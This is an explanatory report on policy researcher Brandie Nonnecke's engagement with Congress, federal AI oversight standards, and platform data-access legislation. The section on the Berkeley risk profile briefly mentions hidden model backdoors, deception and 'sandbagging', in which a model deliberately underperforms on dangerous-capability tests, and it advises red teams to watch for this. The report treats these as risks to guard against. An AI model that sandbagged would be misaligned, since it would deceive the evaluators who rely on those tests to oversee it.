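# Brandie Nonnecke's engagement with Congress and federal AI policy

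## Who is Brandie Nonnecke, and has she testified before Congress?

Brandie Nonnecke is a technology policy researcher who founded the CITRIS Policy Lab at the University of California, Berkeley. She is now senior policy director at Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington nonprofit that advocates on federal AI policy. She works on AI oversight, government use of AI, and the accountability of large online platforms. In 2023, she spoke with the people who drafted President Biden's executive order on AI. She has also briefed members of Congress and their staff, but as far as the public record shows, she has never testified before Congress, which means giving a statement for the official record as an invited witness at a committee hearing.

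### From telecommunications to AI policy

Nonnecke began as a graphic designer. Karen Vo, who profiled her for the University of California, traces her change of direction to a job she had as a student at Iowa State University, designing a website for a centre that worked in a very poor district of Uganda. Most people there lacked easy access to electricity, but most owned a mobile phone, and farmers used theirs to help keep crops and livestock healthy. Nonnecke became interested in telecommunications policy, earned a doctorate in mass communications from Pennsylvania State University in 2013, and went to Berkeley as a postdoctoral researcher.

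Her interest in online platforms came out of a project there. In 2014 she and two colleagues built the California Report Card with the office of Gavin Newsom, then the state's lieutenant governor. Residents used it to grade the state government on issues such as health care policy and the cost of education. It also showed them other people's contributions so they could say whether they agreed. Nonnecke told Vo that she only later recognised this as a recommender system, the kind of tool Google and other platforms use to choose what people see.

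CITRIS, the Center for Information Technology Research in the Interest of Society, is a University of California research institute spanning the Berkeley, Davis, Merced and Santa Cruz campuses. In late 2018, it made Nonnecke the first director of its new Policy Lab, which recruits researchers from the four campuses to help draft bills and brief bodies such as the California legislature and Congress. CITRIS has since renamed the lab CITRIS Tech Policy.

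At the same time, she was an associate research professor at Berkeley's Goldman School of Public Policy (one later biography uses "adjunct" instead of "research"), a faculty co-director of the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology, and a co-director of the university's AI Policy Hub. She also co-chaired the working group that drew up recommendations on the University of California's use of AI, and from 2022 she led a Berkeley initiative against online disinformation.

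In 2025 Robert Rivas, the speaker of the California State Assembly, appointed Nonnecke to the board of the California Privacy Protection Agency. This was a state post with no federal role. The five-member board sets the agency's enforcement priorities and adopts regulations under the state's consumer privacy laws, according to UC Law SF (2026). In her statement for CITRIS's *Nonnecke named to state privacy protection agency board*, Nonnecke said she looked forward to working on privacy issues "arising from emerging technologies".

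She no longer holds the seat. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) still listed her as a board member at its meeting of 26 September 2025. According to CalPrivacy, as the agency now calls itself, Rivas appointed Nicole Ozer, a civil liberties lawyer, in December. The agency announced the appointment on 12 January 2026. Smalley, in *California privacy agency appoints surveillance expert to board*, reported that Ozer was replacing Nonnecke but gave no reason. Nonnecke therefore served on the board for at most a year.

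Nonnecke had joined ARI by mid-June 2025, but her biographies don't give a more exact date. *Don't Give In to FOMO* (2025), a Publishers Weekly interview of 16 June, describes her as having "recently transitioned" from the Policy Lab. Four days later, she published an analysis, *State-Level AI Laws May Drive Adoption of AI Tools* (Nonnecke, 2025), which she signed as ARI's senior policy director. For at least part of that year, she was helping to govern a state regulator while working for a national advocacy group.

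Brad Carson, a former congressman, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in late 2023 to help federal policymakers develop a framework for governing fast-moving technologies, according to the group's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*. ARI calls itself bipartisan. Nonnecke's move there from Berkeley matters to anyone trying to work out her own views, because she published at Berkeley as an academic, usually with co-authors, and now works for an organisation with its own positions, some of which it took before she arrived.

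### How outsiders reach federal policymakers

People outside government can advise Congress and federal agencies in several ways, some of which leave far more documentation than others.

Testimony leaves the most documentation. A committee invites a witness, who submits a written statement, speaks at the hearing and takes questions from members. The government later prints the proceedings. The volume for the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's 21 May 2025 hearing, *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2025), includes prepared statements and the witnesses' answers to members' written questions. Anyone can use these records to check what a witness recommended and how the witness defended it.

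House Rule XI also requires anyone who testifies in a non-governmental capacity to file a disclosure. Witnesses must attach a curriculum vitae and list any federal grants or contracts, and any payments from foreign governments, that relate to the subject of the hearing and that they or an organisation they represent received in the previous 36 months. They must also say whether they are a fiduciary (such as a director, officer or adviser) of any organisation with an interest in the subject. The disclosure must be published 24 hours before the witness appears where practicable, and no later than one day afterwards.

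Ramzanali's (2025) completed form, *Witness Disclosure Requirement*, gives a job title (director of AI and technology policy), lists only "self" as the party represented, and has "N/A" for grants and contracts. The Energy and Commerce Committee's version requires more than the rule does, because it covers grants going back to 1 January 2020. If Nonnecke were to testify to that committee for ARI, she would have to name ARI on the form and list any federal money it had received for work on the topic. People who brief staff do not have to file a similar disclosure beforehand.

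An organisation can also get into a hearing record by sending a written statement instead of appearing. For example, the consumer group Public Citizen addressed its letter *Congress Must Reject Deregulation and Pass Enforceable Federal Protections* (2025) to the leaders of a Senate subcommittee for a hearing on the White House's AI plan. The printed record of a U.S. Senate hearing from about the same time lists a single witness, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Its appendix reproduces letters from outside groups, though no senator questioned those groups.

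Federal agencies also take advice in writing, and when one asks the public for comments, each reply is a dated document with a named sender. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) sent a comment to the White House science office on 14 March 2025 about the AI plan the administration was preparing. The first firm evidence of Nonnecke at the organisation dates from three months later, so there is no basis for attributing the comment to her. A friend-of-the-court brief, in which an outsider offers a court arguments on somebody else's case, appears on the case docket with the names of the people or groups behind it.

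Briefings and ordinary advocacy leave less of a public record than testimony does. A briefing is an informal presentation to members of Congress or their staff. It usually has no official transcript, and what the public knows of it tends to come from the people who gave it. Private meetings leave even less of a record. Registered lobbyists must report the issues they worked on and which chambers or agencies they contacted, but not what they said.

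### The search for a hearing

Two searches for Nonnecke's name in a general web index found no page naming her as a witness at a congressional hearing. The index includes pages from GovInfo (the federal government's publications site), Congress.gov and the House document repository, but the searches did not use those sites' own search tools. Neither search focused on 2025 or 2026, the years in which she has worked full-time on federal policy. They could have missed a recent hearing or one that is not in the index.

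Her biographies also suggest that she has not testified, and they may be better evidence. NISO (2025), a standards organisation that booked her as a keynote speaker, listed her fellowships, her awards and the federal agencies that had cited her work. Tech Policy Press' *Brandie Nonnecke* includes much of the same information. Neither mentions testimony, which people in her line of work seldom leave out. She is also absent from the witness list that the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) printed for a hearing of 5 June 2025 on the government's use of AI, one of her subjects. The five witnesses included Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, and the Harvard lecturer Bruce Schneier. Her absence from one hearing proves very little, since committees choose a handful of people from a large field.

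Some of the confusion may come from accounts such as Vo's, which describes Nonnecke giving "briefings before the Senate Commerce Committee". A quick reader could easily mistake these for testimony, but Vo mentions no hearing.

### The visit of February 2019

Nonnecke made the first of her two documented trips to Washington a few months after the Policy Lab opened. On 11 February 2019 President Trump signed an executive order on maintaining American leadership in artificial intelligence, launching the American AI Initiative, which was to focus federal resources on developing AI to promote prosperity, security and quality of life. Later that month Nonnecke spent two days in Washington with Costas Spanos, then the director of CITRIS, and Michelle Moskowitz of Berkeley's government relations office.

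According to CITRIS's account of the trip, the delegation met with the White House science office and with congressional representatives and staffers to discuss the order and offer the new lab as a source of expertise. Spanos and Nonnecke also gave a briefing, "Harnessing the Power of AI", to nearly 50 congressional staffers. The visit was partly meant to explain to staffers where the technology stood and where it might be in 20 years, and to identify priorities on privacy and data security. Nonnecke argued for the lab on the grounds that policymakers sometimes do not understand the technology and the people who build it might not understand how regulation works.

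Her one concrete request was for Congress to keep funding AI research through agencies such as the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, especially research that combines the technical side of AI with the social sciences and humanities. A president can set agencies' priorities by executive order, but only Congress can appropriate the money.

The trip was also partly institutional advocacy, since a university research institute was asking for research funding and the delegation included a member of the university's government relations staff. The case for studying AI's social effects may still be a good one, but it came from an interested party. In her published remarks from the trip, Nonnecke didn't call for any new regulation or take a position on any bill, though her later recommendations on AI oversight go much further.

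Next, the lab planned a meeting of academics and companies on how to carry out the order in California, and an AI policy briefing at the state capitol on 1 April, together with Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology.

### The visit of November 2023

Nonnecke made her second trip to Capitol Hill in November 2023, with several other University of California researchers. President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, at the end of October. Vo reports that the researchers briefed the Senate Commerce Committee and members of Congress and spoke to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Nonnecke was also invited separately to speak at a roundtable with the order's drafters, where she could give them direct feedback on it.

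Public attention to AI had grown enormously since 2019, and Nonnecke's stated purpose had changed with it. She told Vo the goal was to "cut through the hype". She thought headlines about AI taking over, robots replacing workers and the death of creativity made the situation look dystopian, and she wanted to give policymakers a more nuanced account of the risks and benefits.

The roundtable is the closest documented contact between Nonnecke and the officials who drafted a federal AI policy, but it doesn't show that she influenced policy. Vo doesn't report what she told the drafters, so nobody can compare her advice with what the administration did next. Biden had already signed the order, so her comments came too late to change its text. They could still have affected how agencies carried it out or what officials wrote afterwards, but showing that would take some record of what she said. The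 profile also comes from her own university, which had good reason to present the trip as a success.

At about the same time, the University of California was pressing Congress to pass the CREATE AI Act, which was meant to give researchers shared access to computing power and data for AI work. Maldonado (2023), the university's vice president for research and innovation, endorsed the bill in a letter of 9 November 2023 to Representatives Anna Eshoo, Michael McCaul, Donald Beyer and Jay Obernolte, and urged Congress to pass it swiftly and appropriate money for it. Maldonado opens the letter by describing the university as the largest recipient of National Science Foundation funding, which makes its stake in the bill clear.

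Maldonado alone signed the letter endorsing the bill, on behalf of the university, so it is evidence only of the position of Nonnecke's employer. Vo does not mention the bill in describing the November visit. Nonnecke may well have supported it, as the endorsement fits well with what she had asked for in 2019.

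## What has she recommended on AI oversight and government use of AI?

Nonnecke's most detailed advice on AI oversight is in two documents she produced with others. One sets out risk-management practices for companies that build general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task and on which developers build other products. The other is a 2021 report on how the University of California should buy and use AI. Both advise organisations to assess a system's risks early, keep checking it and tell outsiders what they find. In 2023 Nonnecke and her co-authors also called for federal legislation to make such practices compulsory for developers of the most capable models, but Congress has not passed it.

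### The risk profile for general-purpose AI

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance. The framework divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers an organisation's policies, roles and responsibilities. "Map" covers identifying risks in context, "measure" covers rating qualities such as safety, privacy and fairness, and "manage" covers deciding which risks to prioritise, avoid, reduce or accept. Each function has numbered subcategories. Map 1.5, for example, is a single sentence on determining and documenting how much risk the organisation will tolerate.

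That sentence has to apply to both a bank's credit-scoring tool and a frontier chatbot, because NIST wrote the framework for all kinds of AI systems. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) add guidance for general-purpose models to the framework's subcategories where they think it is needed. Under Map 1.5, they advise developers to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and to consider a margin of safety, because large models can have unexpected abilities. Nonnecke is the third of eight authors, so these recommendations are not hers alone.

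The authors wrote mainly for developers of large, state-of-the-art models, including open-source projects and laboratories that keep their models in-house. They treat nine steps as the minimum:

| NIST function | Priority steps in the profile |
|---|---|
| Govern | Take on the risk work your organisation is best placed to do; report risk factors to users, regulators and other outsiders |
| Map | Set risk thresholds; identify foreseeable uses and misuses; identify possible severe or catastrophic impacts |
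| Measure | Use red teams (testers who attack the model to find its weaknesses); track important risks even if nobody can measure them yet |
| Manage | Bring all these steps into go/no-go decisions; apply controls such as independent audits and gradual scaling-up |

The newest version, 1.1, dates from January 2025. It was the first annual update, according to CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*. The nine steps are almost word for word those of 2023, but much of the material around them changed. Version 1.1 focuses more on the underlying models and less on the products built on them. It expands the material on manipulation and deception, labour-market disruption, hidden backdoors that may be impossible to remove, and "sandbagging", in which a model underperforms on a test of its dangerous abilities. It also adds actions from a generative AI profile that NIST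 published in July 2024.

The Policy Lab's website lists the Berkeley document under a title beginning with "NIST", although NIST did not write it. Berkeley published a companion profile on AI agents, which act with some autonomy, in February 2026, but PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) does not include Nonnecke among the profile's authors.

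### A release decision, step by step

Suppose a company's testers find that its new model gives a novice real help towards making a biological weapon. The company had planned to publish the model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone could download and run.

If the company has followed the profile, it will already have a written threshold for unacceptable risk. It will also have expected this kind of misuse, because Barrett and colleagues list help with biological weapons as a foreseeable misuse. It should next find out how serious the problem is by having red teams probe the model further. These teams should be separate enough from the developers to be fairly unbiased, and should consider that the model might be deliberately underperforming. The company should record any risks they suspect but can't measure in a register and track them.

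The profile assigns each task to whoever has the access and information to do it, so the company can't leave the problem to the businesses that will build on its model. Only the original developer can examine the training data and test the model before release. The profile also suggests three lines of defence inside the company: a research team that answers to the chief executive, and risk-management and internal audit teams that report to the board or its committees. The company's leaders therefore get findings not only from the people who want to release the model.

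The company then makes a go/no-go decision. If the risk is over the threshold, it should stop. The paper quotes NIST's advice that a developer facing catastrophic risks should safely halt work on the system, and its release, until it can keep those risks under control. If new safeguards bring the risk below the threshold, the company can release the model in stages, beginning with access through its own servers. It should publish the weights only after a sufficient period without substantial harm, because it cannot recall them or shut down what others build with them. The paper concedes that enough confidence to publish the weights would be particularly hard to reach for the most capable models. Whatever the company decides, it should record its reasons and publish what it can, holding back details that would help an attacker.

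The threshold is the weak point in this process because each company sets its own. Barrett and colleagues say it should reflect widely shared ideas of unacceptable risk as well as the company's own risk tolerance, and that it can be a number or a description. Two developers could still follow the same steps, get the same test results and reach opposite decisions.

*Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* (2023), by Barrett, Newman and colleagues, describes a test of the guidance on GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. They rated how far each model's developer had fulfilled each step as high, medium, low or unclear. Because they had only public information and were judging finished models, the exercise is better at showing what the steps mean in practice than whether following them makes a model safer.

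### Advice to a public body

*Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, a University of California report published in October 2021, comes closest to a Nonnecke plan for government use of AI, although it was written for a university and not for federal agencies. It looks closely at health, human resources, policing and the student experience. Nonnecke co-chaired the working group that produced it, which had 32 members from all ten campuses and met monthly from August 2020 to August 2021, according to CITRIS Policy Lab's *Reports & Publications*.

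The group made four main recommendations. The university should build a set of responsible AI principles into its purchasing and oversight, and set up councils on each campus, with coordination across the system. It should also assess the risks and impacts of AI tools when buying them and throughout their use, and list its AI tools in a public database.

The emphasis on purchasing makes sense for a body that buys much of its software. A university can't red-team a supplier's model during training, but it can refuse to sign the contract. Many federal agencies are in the same position, so the advice would transfer fairly well, though with limits, because a university does not run border controls or decide claims for federal benefits. Vo reports that Nonnecke later joined the UC AI Council, which took over putting the principles into practice.

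The CITRIS Policy Lab has also advised the state of California on generative AI. It recommended training state employees in what the tools can and can't do, and urged the state to review the other kinds of AI it was already using. This advice came from the lab as an institution and, again, was not addressed to the federal government.

### How the advice compares with Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their security measures and red-team test results to the federal government. It also directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies' spending and management, to set minimum practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety.

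| Subject | Nonnecke's co-written advice | Executive Order 14110 | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Red-team models for dangerous capabilities and use the results in release decisions | Companies report red-team results; release does not depend on them | Resemblance |
| Reporting | Share risk information with regulators, other developers and the public | Companies report to the federal government | Resemblance at first; the 2025 profile then drew on the order |
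| Agency use | Assess AI tools at purchase and throughout their use (addressed to a university) | Minimum practices for uses affecting rights or safety | Resemblance |
| Public record | Database of the university's AI tools | Agencies continue to publish inventories of their AI uses | Resemblance |

The first full version of the profile and Nonnecke's roundtable with the order's drafters both came in November 2023, after Biden had signed the order, so neither could have shaped it. Barrett and colleagues had collected comments on earlier drafts of the profile from people in government, among others, but there is no evidence that the order's drafters used those drafts. The order's influence on the profile is documented. Version 1.1 lists the order's reporting duties among the rules developers should check, and its definition of a frontier model matches the order's.

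The university report came two years earlier, but its idea of a public database already had a precedent in Washington. President Trump had ordered agencies in December 2020 to compile inventories of their AI uses.

### Did the White House cite her work?

Vo writes that the White House has cited Nonnecke's work but does not name the document. The most likely candidate is the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a non-binding set of principles for protecting the public from harmful automated systems. Its appendix lists the CITRIS Policy Lab among more than 50 organisations that took part in meetings with the White House science office. The list also includes Google, Meta, the American Civil Liberties Union and the US Chamber of Commerce.

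That is a fairly minor acknowledgement of the lab. None of the Blueprint's 115 endnotes cites Nonnecke or the lab. According to the appendix, only some of the meetings were about the Blueprint, while others gave officials general background, and it doesn't specify which kind the lab attended. CITRIS describes the lab as having been "consulted on the report and thanked", which is roughly accurate but doesn't amount to a citation of her work. Another White House document may cite it, but until one is identified, the claim is best read as a loose description of the Blueprint.

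Biden's 2023 order later required OMB to draw its minimum practices for agencies partly from the Blueprint and partly from the NIST framework. So the lab met the people who produced a document that contributed to federal rules, but it is unknown what the lab told them or whether they used any of it.

### After the revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which ended its reporting duties for developers. OMB kept the rules for agencies in revised form, replacing the Biden-era guidance in April 2025 with two memoranda, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. M-25-21 sets requirements for "high-impact" AI, roughly meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, keep humans in charge and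 offer people a way to appeal. An agency that can't meet these requirements must stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

Much of this resembles the University of California's advice, especially in combining assessment before use with monitoring afterwards. These ideas were common in AI governance by 2025, and no evidence links OMB's version to Nonnecke.

For developers, the main federal measure is now Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. He gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence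 Innovation and Security* (2026) states that this part of the order must not be read as authorizing compulsory licensing. An earlier draft had a 90-day window. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, it was cut after industry representatives argued that it would slow releases.

James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security points out in the think tank's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) that the scheme covers only cyber risks and leaves out models that companies use only internally. He says leaving those out could encourage companies to keep more of their models in-house. His colleague Vivek Chilukuri thinks a voluntary arrangement can work for a time but leaves national security to the goodwill of a few companies.

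The Berkeley profile is broader than the 2026 order on both of Sanders's points, since it covers biological risks and models that are never released. If the company in the example above followed the profile, it would have to address its model's ability to help with biological weapons. Under the order, that ability would not bring the model into the federal scheme. However, the company is free to ignore both the profile and the federal scheme.

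### Voluntary standards and their costs

That freedom is the main objection to the profile, because the careless developers who most need it are the least likely to use it. Barrett and colleagues largely agree. In their 2023 article, they call standards "just a first step" and ask that they be made mandatory for developers of these models and that regulators get the authority and resources to enforce them. They cite the leadership upheaval at OpenAI in November 2023 as a sign that voluntary commitments are fragile when they depend on executives' support. In July 2024, CITRIS reported that Nonnecke herself was encouraging federal enforcement of the voluntary commitments AI companies had made to the White House.

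The 2023 article cites two bills as examples of a standards-based approach, the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act and the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act. Neither became law. The first would have required federal agencies to use the NIST framework, which falls well short of binding the companies that build frontier models.

Another complaint about detailed standards is that they most burden small developers, who can't afford a red team, a risk office and an internal auditor. Barrett and colleagues answer that most small developers will be little affected, because businesses that build on someone else's model need only parts of the guidance, generally the cheaper ones, and makers of small, narrow systems aren't covered. This is reasonable for those two groups, though it depends on what Barrett and colleagues expect compliance to cost.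 It is less convincing for small laboratories and open-source projects that train their own general-purpose models, because the guidance covers them whatever their size.

The two replies also conflict. While the profile is voluntary, a small laboratory can skip whatever it can't afford. If Congress made the standards mandatory, as the authors want, it would have to decide whether to exempt small laboratories, even though they can still produce dangerous models. A threshold based on a model's capabilities would fit the authors' reasoning better than one based on company size, but some small developers would still face large bills.

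## What has she proposed to hold online platforms accountable?

Nonnecke's main proposal is to give independent researchers a legal right to study large online platforms' data. She argued for this in the journal *Science* in February 2022 with Camille Carlton, then at the Center for Humane Technology. The European Union now has a law on researcher access. Senators have introduced an American bill three times since 2022, but it has never passed. In 2023, Nonnecke joined a Supreme Court brief that supported Google and defended platforms' legal protection when they recommend users' content. In 2026, writing for ARI, she asked Congress to give platforms and AI developers a legal duty to protect minors.

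### The case for opening up platform data

Outsiders can read individual posts on Facebook or YouTube, but they usually can't tell how far the site's recommender system spread those posts or who was behind a disinformation campaign. Nonnecke told Lempinen (2022), in *Thwarting disinformation, defending democracy*, that even as a researcher she found it hard to see how such a campaign went viral. Some researchers had used careful experiments to infer how a recommender system behaved, but she described this as difficult.

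Platforms say they share so little data because laws and regulatory duties are unclear, according to the article summary in CITRIS's *Nonnecke discusses demand for data transparency in Science article*. In the interview, however, Nonnecke said companies want to protect themselves and their shareholders and would rather not show the world "the skeletons in their closet". A law that specifies what platforms must share and with whom would address both the legal uncertainty and the companies' reluctance.

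Nonnecke and Carlton wanted binding law because large platforms may not feel obliged to follow a voluntary code. The European Commission had a code of practice on disinformation that was meant to support researchers' access to data. Nonnecke acknowledged that some companies had made sustained efforts to work with academics, but said they had at times released incomplete data.

The article described the EU's Digital Services Act and the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (PATA) in the US Senate as the most comprehensive proposals in their regions. Nonnecke called such laws potentially "transformative", but she was concerned that rules on computing infrastructure and cybersecurity could leave only wealthy institutions with access to the data, making the group of researchers less diverse. She also wanted platforms to supply metadata with each dataset, including a record of how they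 had cleaned or changed it.

She compared the situation to tobacco regulation, where companies denied the evidence until Congress acted on it. The comparison is a little awkward because, by her own account, research on platforms had not reached that stage. She told Lempinen that recommender systems favour sensational material because people engage with it. Three months later, the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily told a Senate subcommittee that most academic work suggested people more often seek out harmful content than have it forced on them. This disagreement is a good reason to open up the data, but it also makes it harder to claim in advance, as Nonnecke did, that the bills were "necessary to protect democracy". Access would help researchers measure the harms, but lawmakers would still have to decide how to address them.

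### How PATA would work

PATA began as a discussion draft in 2021. Senators introduced it in 2022 and again in June 2023, according to Tech Policy Press' *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act Reintroduced in Senate*. The steps below follow the U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2023). *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, from the bill tracker PolicyRisk, describes the same basic procedure in the current version.

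Take a political scientist who wants to know whether a large video site's recommender system spread a false rumour about polling places.

1. She applies to the National Science Foundation (NSF). She must belong to a US university or nonprofit, and her project must be noncommercial and in the public interest. It also needs approval or an exemption from an ethics board. Anyone affiliated with a police or intelligence agency is ineligible.
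2. The NSF reviews the project's scientific merit. With the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), it then decides which data she needs. The request must be feasible and proportionate, and must not unduly burden the platform or cover data she could get elsewhere. Private messages, biometric data and precise locations are always off limits.
3. The FTC reviews the privacy and security risks and sets safeguards. These can include encryption, removing details that identify people, and logging every keystroke. It can also make the platform provide a secure environment for the work. The researcher must show that she can comply.
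4. The platform can appeal on the grounds that it can't provide the data, that access would seriously endanger security or privacy, or that the safeguards are too weak. Otherwise it must supply the data.
5. Before she publishes, the FTC checks her analysis for personal information and trade secrets.

If the platform refuses to comply, the FTC can penalise it as it would for an unfair or deceptive business practice, and the researcher can ask a court to order the release. A platform that follows the rules is immune from lawsuits over the release itself. A researcher who violates the safeguards, even through negligence, could face civil or criminal action.

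The bill would also protect researchers and journalists who collect material from platforms on their own, for example with automated tools or browser plug-ins. It would require platforms to publish libraries of advertisements, data on widely viewed posts, and reports on their ranking algorithms at least twice a year.

The 2023 text only partly addresses Nonnecke's reservations. A small college could fail at the third step because it lacks secure systems, although the bill lets researchers apply as a consortium and the FTC could require the platform to provide the workspace. Platforms would have to publish "data dictionaries" describing their main datasets, which would help researchers decide what to request. The bill does not expressly require the record of data cleaning and changes that she wanted.

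It also gives two federal agencies broad discretion. They may not reject an applicant because of political affiliation, but no court can review their decision on whether a project qualifies. If they turned down an applicant because the administration disliked the line of research, the applicant would have little recourse.

Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Bill Cassidy, a Republican, introduced the current version, the U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2025), on 1 December 2025. It went to the Commerce Committee, and PolicyRisk lists one other cosponsor and no recorded votes. Unless Congress passes it by early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (2026) lists Mozilla, Common Sense Media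 and the American Psychological Association among the endorsers, but not ARI or the Center for Humane Technology.

### What Europe did

The Digital Services Act became law in 2022. Its data-access provision, which was Article 31 in drafts, is now Article 40. Researchers apply to national regulators called Digital Services Coordinators, and the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the final decision. For many of the largest American companies, that country is Ireland.

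| | PATA | Article 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Bill in a Senate committee | Law; applications for non-public data possible since 29 October 2025 |
| Services covered | Social platforms with at least 50 million monthly US users | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users |
| Who decides | NSF on merit, FTC on privacy and security | National regulators |
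| Permitted research | Public-interest study of activity on a platform | Study of "systemic risks" in the EU and of measures against them |
| Platform's objections | Data unavailable, security or privacy at risk, safeguards too weak | Data unavailable, or security or confidential information at risk |
| Penalties | FTC enforcement; researchers can also sue | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

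PATA would allow a wider range of questions than the European law, since an applicant would not have to connect the project to a category of risk. But its definition of a platform leaves out search engines, which the European law covers.

When the European Commission was preparing the detailed rules for Article 40, the CITRIS Policy Lab recommended an independent body to help vet researchers and their projects. It warned that national regulators might lack the expertise and staff to do this promptly. It also asked for requirements on access through APIs, which let a researcher's software request data directly.

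Article 40 also entitles researchers to a platform's public data without requiring regulators to vet them first. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this kind of access.

### The Senate hearing of May 2022

On 4 May 2022, less than three months after the *Science* article appeared, Coons chaired a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on the same question (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Platform Transparency*, 2022). The witnesses included Persily, his Stanford colleague Daphne Keller, and Brandon Silverman, who co-founded CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking what spreads on social media. Nonnecke has no documented role in the hearing.

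CrowdTangle illustrates the problem with voluntary access. Facebook bought it in 2016, and *Testimony of Brandon Silverman* (Silverman, 2022) quotes a newspaper calling it perhaps the most effective transparency tool in social media's history. Meta, Facebook's parent company, shut it down in August 2024.

Persily (2022), in *Testimony of Professor Nathaniel Persily*, described a similar experience with Social Science One, a project he co-founded to give academics access to Facebook data. A privacy group complained to regulators within weeks of the project's announcement. Facebook, already under pressure over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, added statistical noise to the data to prevent anyone from identifying individuals. The company's scientists later found that the dataset left out about a third of the US population, mainly people whose politics Facebook had not classified. Some researchers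 had already published papers using it.

Persily concluded that companies will always think the drawbacks of sharing data outweigh the benefits until a law changes their incentives. He also expected platforms to behave better if they knew outsiders could see the same data as their own staff. His evidence supports Nonnecke and Carlton's case for a mandate, though a company could also leave out a third of the population by mistake under a mandate. The metadata Nonnecke asked for would make such mistakes easier to catch.

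Keller supported transparency laws too, but thought that careless drafting could do serious damage. Keller (2022), in *Statement of Daphne Keller*, warned of surveillance, since police might obtain through researchers information they would otherwise need a warrant to get. Collecting public posts in one place could also make people more guarded. PATA's public reporting would begin at 25,000 followers, and Keller, who was nearing that number on Twitter, expected the reporting to change what she wrote there.

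She also saw a conflict between research and privacy that no technical fix fully removes. To check whether a platform removes posts fairly, for example, researchers need to see the removed posts, and some will be about an illness or a bereavement. Deleting names may not help, since researchers have identified individuals in supposedly anonymous health and film-viewing records.

Keller's other main concern was that rules written for Google could burden its smaller potential competitors, because tracking and reporting data takes staff time. She suggested that regulators "experiment on the giants first". Keller disclosed that she had once worked at Google and had recently consulted for Pinterest, one of the smaller platforms. Persily agreed with most of her criticisms and wanted to limit the duties to Facebook, Google, TikTok and Twitter.

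The 2023 bill deals with several of these points. It bars government bodies from seeking the data from researchers, and bars researchers from passing it to anyone else. Its threshold of 50 million users exempts small firms. Keller had also objected to making platforms' immunity from lawsuits depend on transparency, and the 2023 bill relies on FTC enforcement instead. The bill keeps the 25,000-follower threshold.

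Persily's written testimony does not refer to the *Science* article. No known FTC document confirms the claim that the commission has cited Nonnecke's work. Its June 2022 report to Congress on using AI against online harms would be a sensible place to look, because it discussed researchers' access to platform data.

### The brief in *Gonzalez v. Google*

Nonnecke next addressed Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. Islamic State attackers killed Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student, in Paris in November 2015. Her family sued Google under the Anti-Terrorism Act, alleging that YouTube had recommended the group's videos. They argued that Section 230 protects a site when it displays a user's video but not when it recommends one.

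In January 2023 Nonnecke and five other technologists joined the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, in a friend-of-the-court brief supporting Google. CITRIS's *Nonnecke co-authors Gonzalez v. Google amicus brief* calls her a co-author. The brief lists her among the parties submitting it and names four of the group's lawyers as counsel, so she endorsed its arguments but may not have drafted any particular passage.

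The lawyers Nojeim, Jain and colleagues (2023) argued in *Brief of Center for Democracy & Technology and 6 Technologists* that displaying and recommending are technically the same thing. A typical Facebook user might have more than 1,000 new posts from friends waiting at each login, so the site has to choose which to show. It scores the posts and shows those with the highest scores. The score may draw on what the user typed, rated or lingered over, or on what similar people liked. Even a feed that puts the newest posts first is recommending recent posts, and it favors whoever posts most often.

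The family suggested that search engines were different because users ask them for something. But search engines also rank results using information other than the query. Nojeim and colleagues cited research suggesting that this personalisation might account for 5% to 40% of Google's top results, depending on the topic. They added that "targeted", another word the family used to separate recommendations from ordinary display, has no standard technical definition.

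They asked the Court to affirm the lower court's ruling for Google and hold that Section 230 covers claims based on recommendations. Otherwise, they warned, sites would remove lawful material to be safe. A restaurant review site might delete a harsh review if the owner threatened to sue, but would have no such reason to delete a flattering one. Automated filters would remove even more lawful material. Instagram had once removed posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque because a designated terrorist organisation has "al-Aqsa" in its name.

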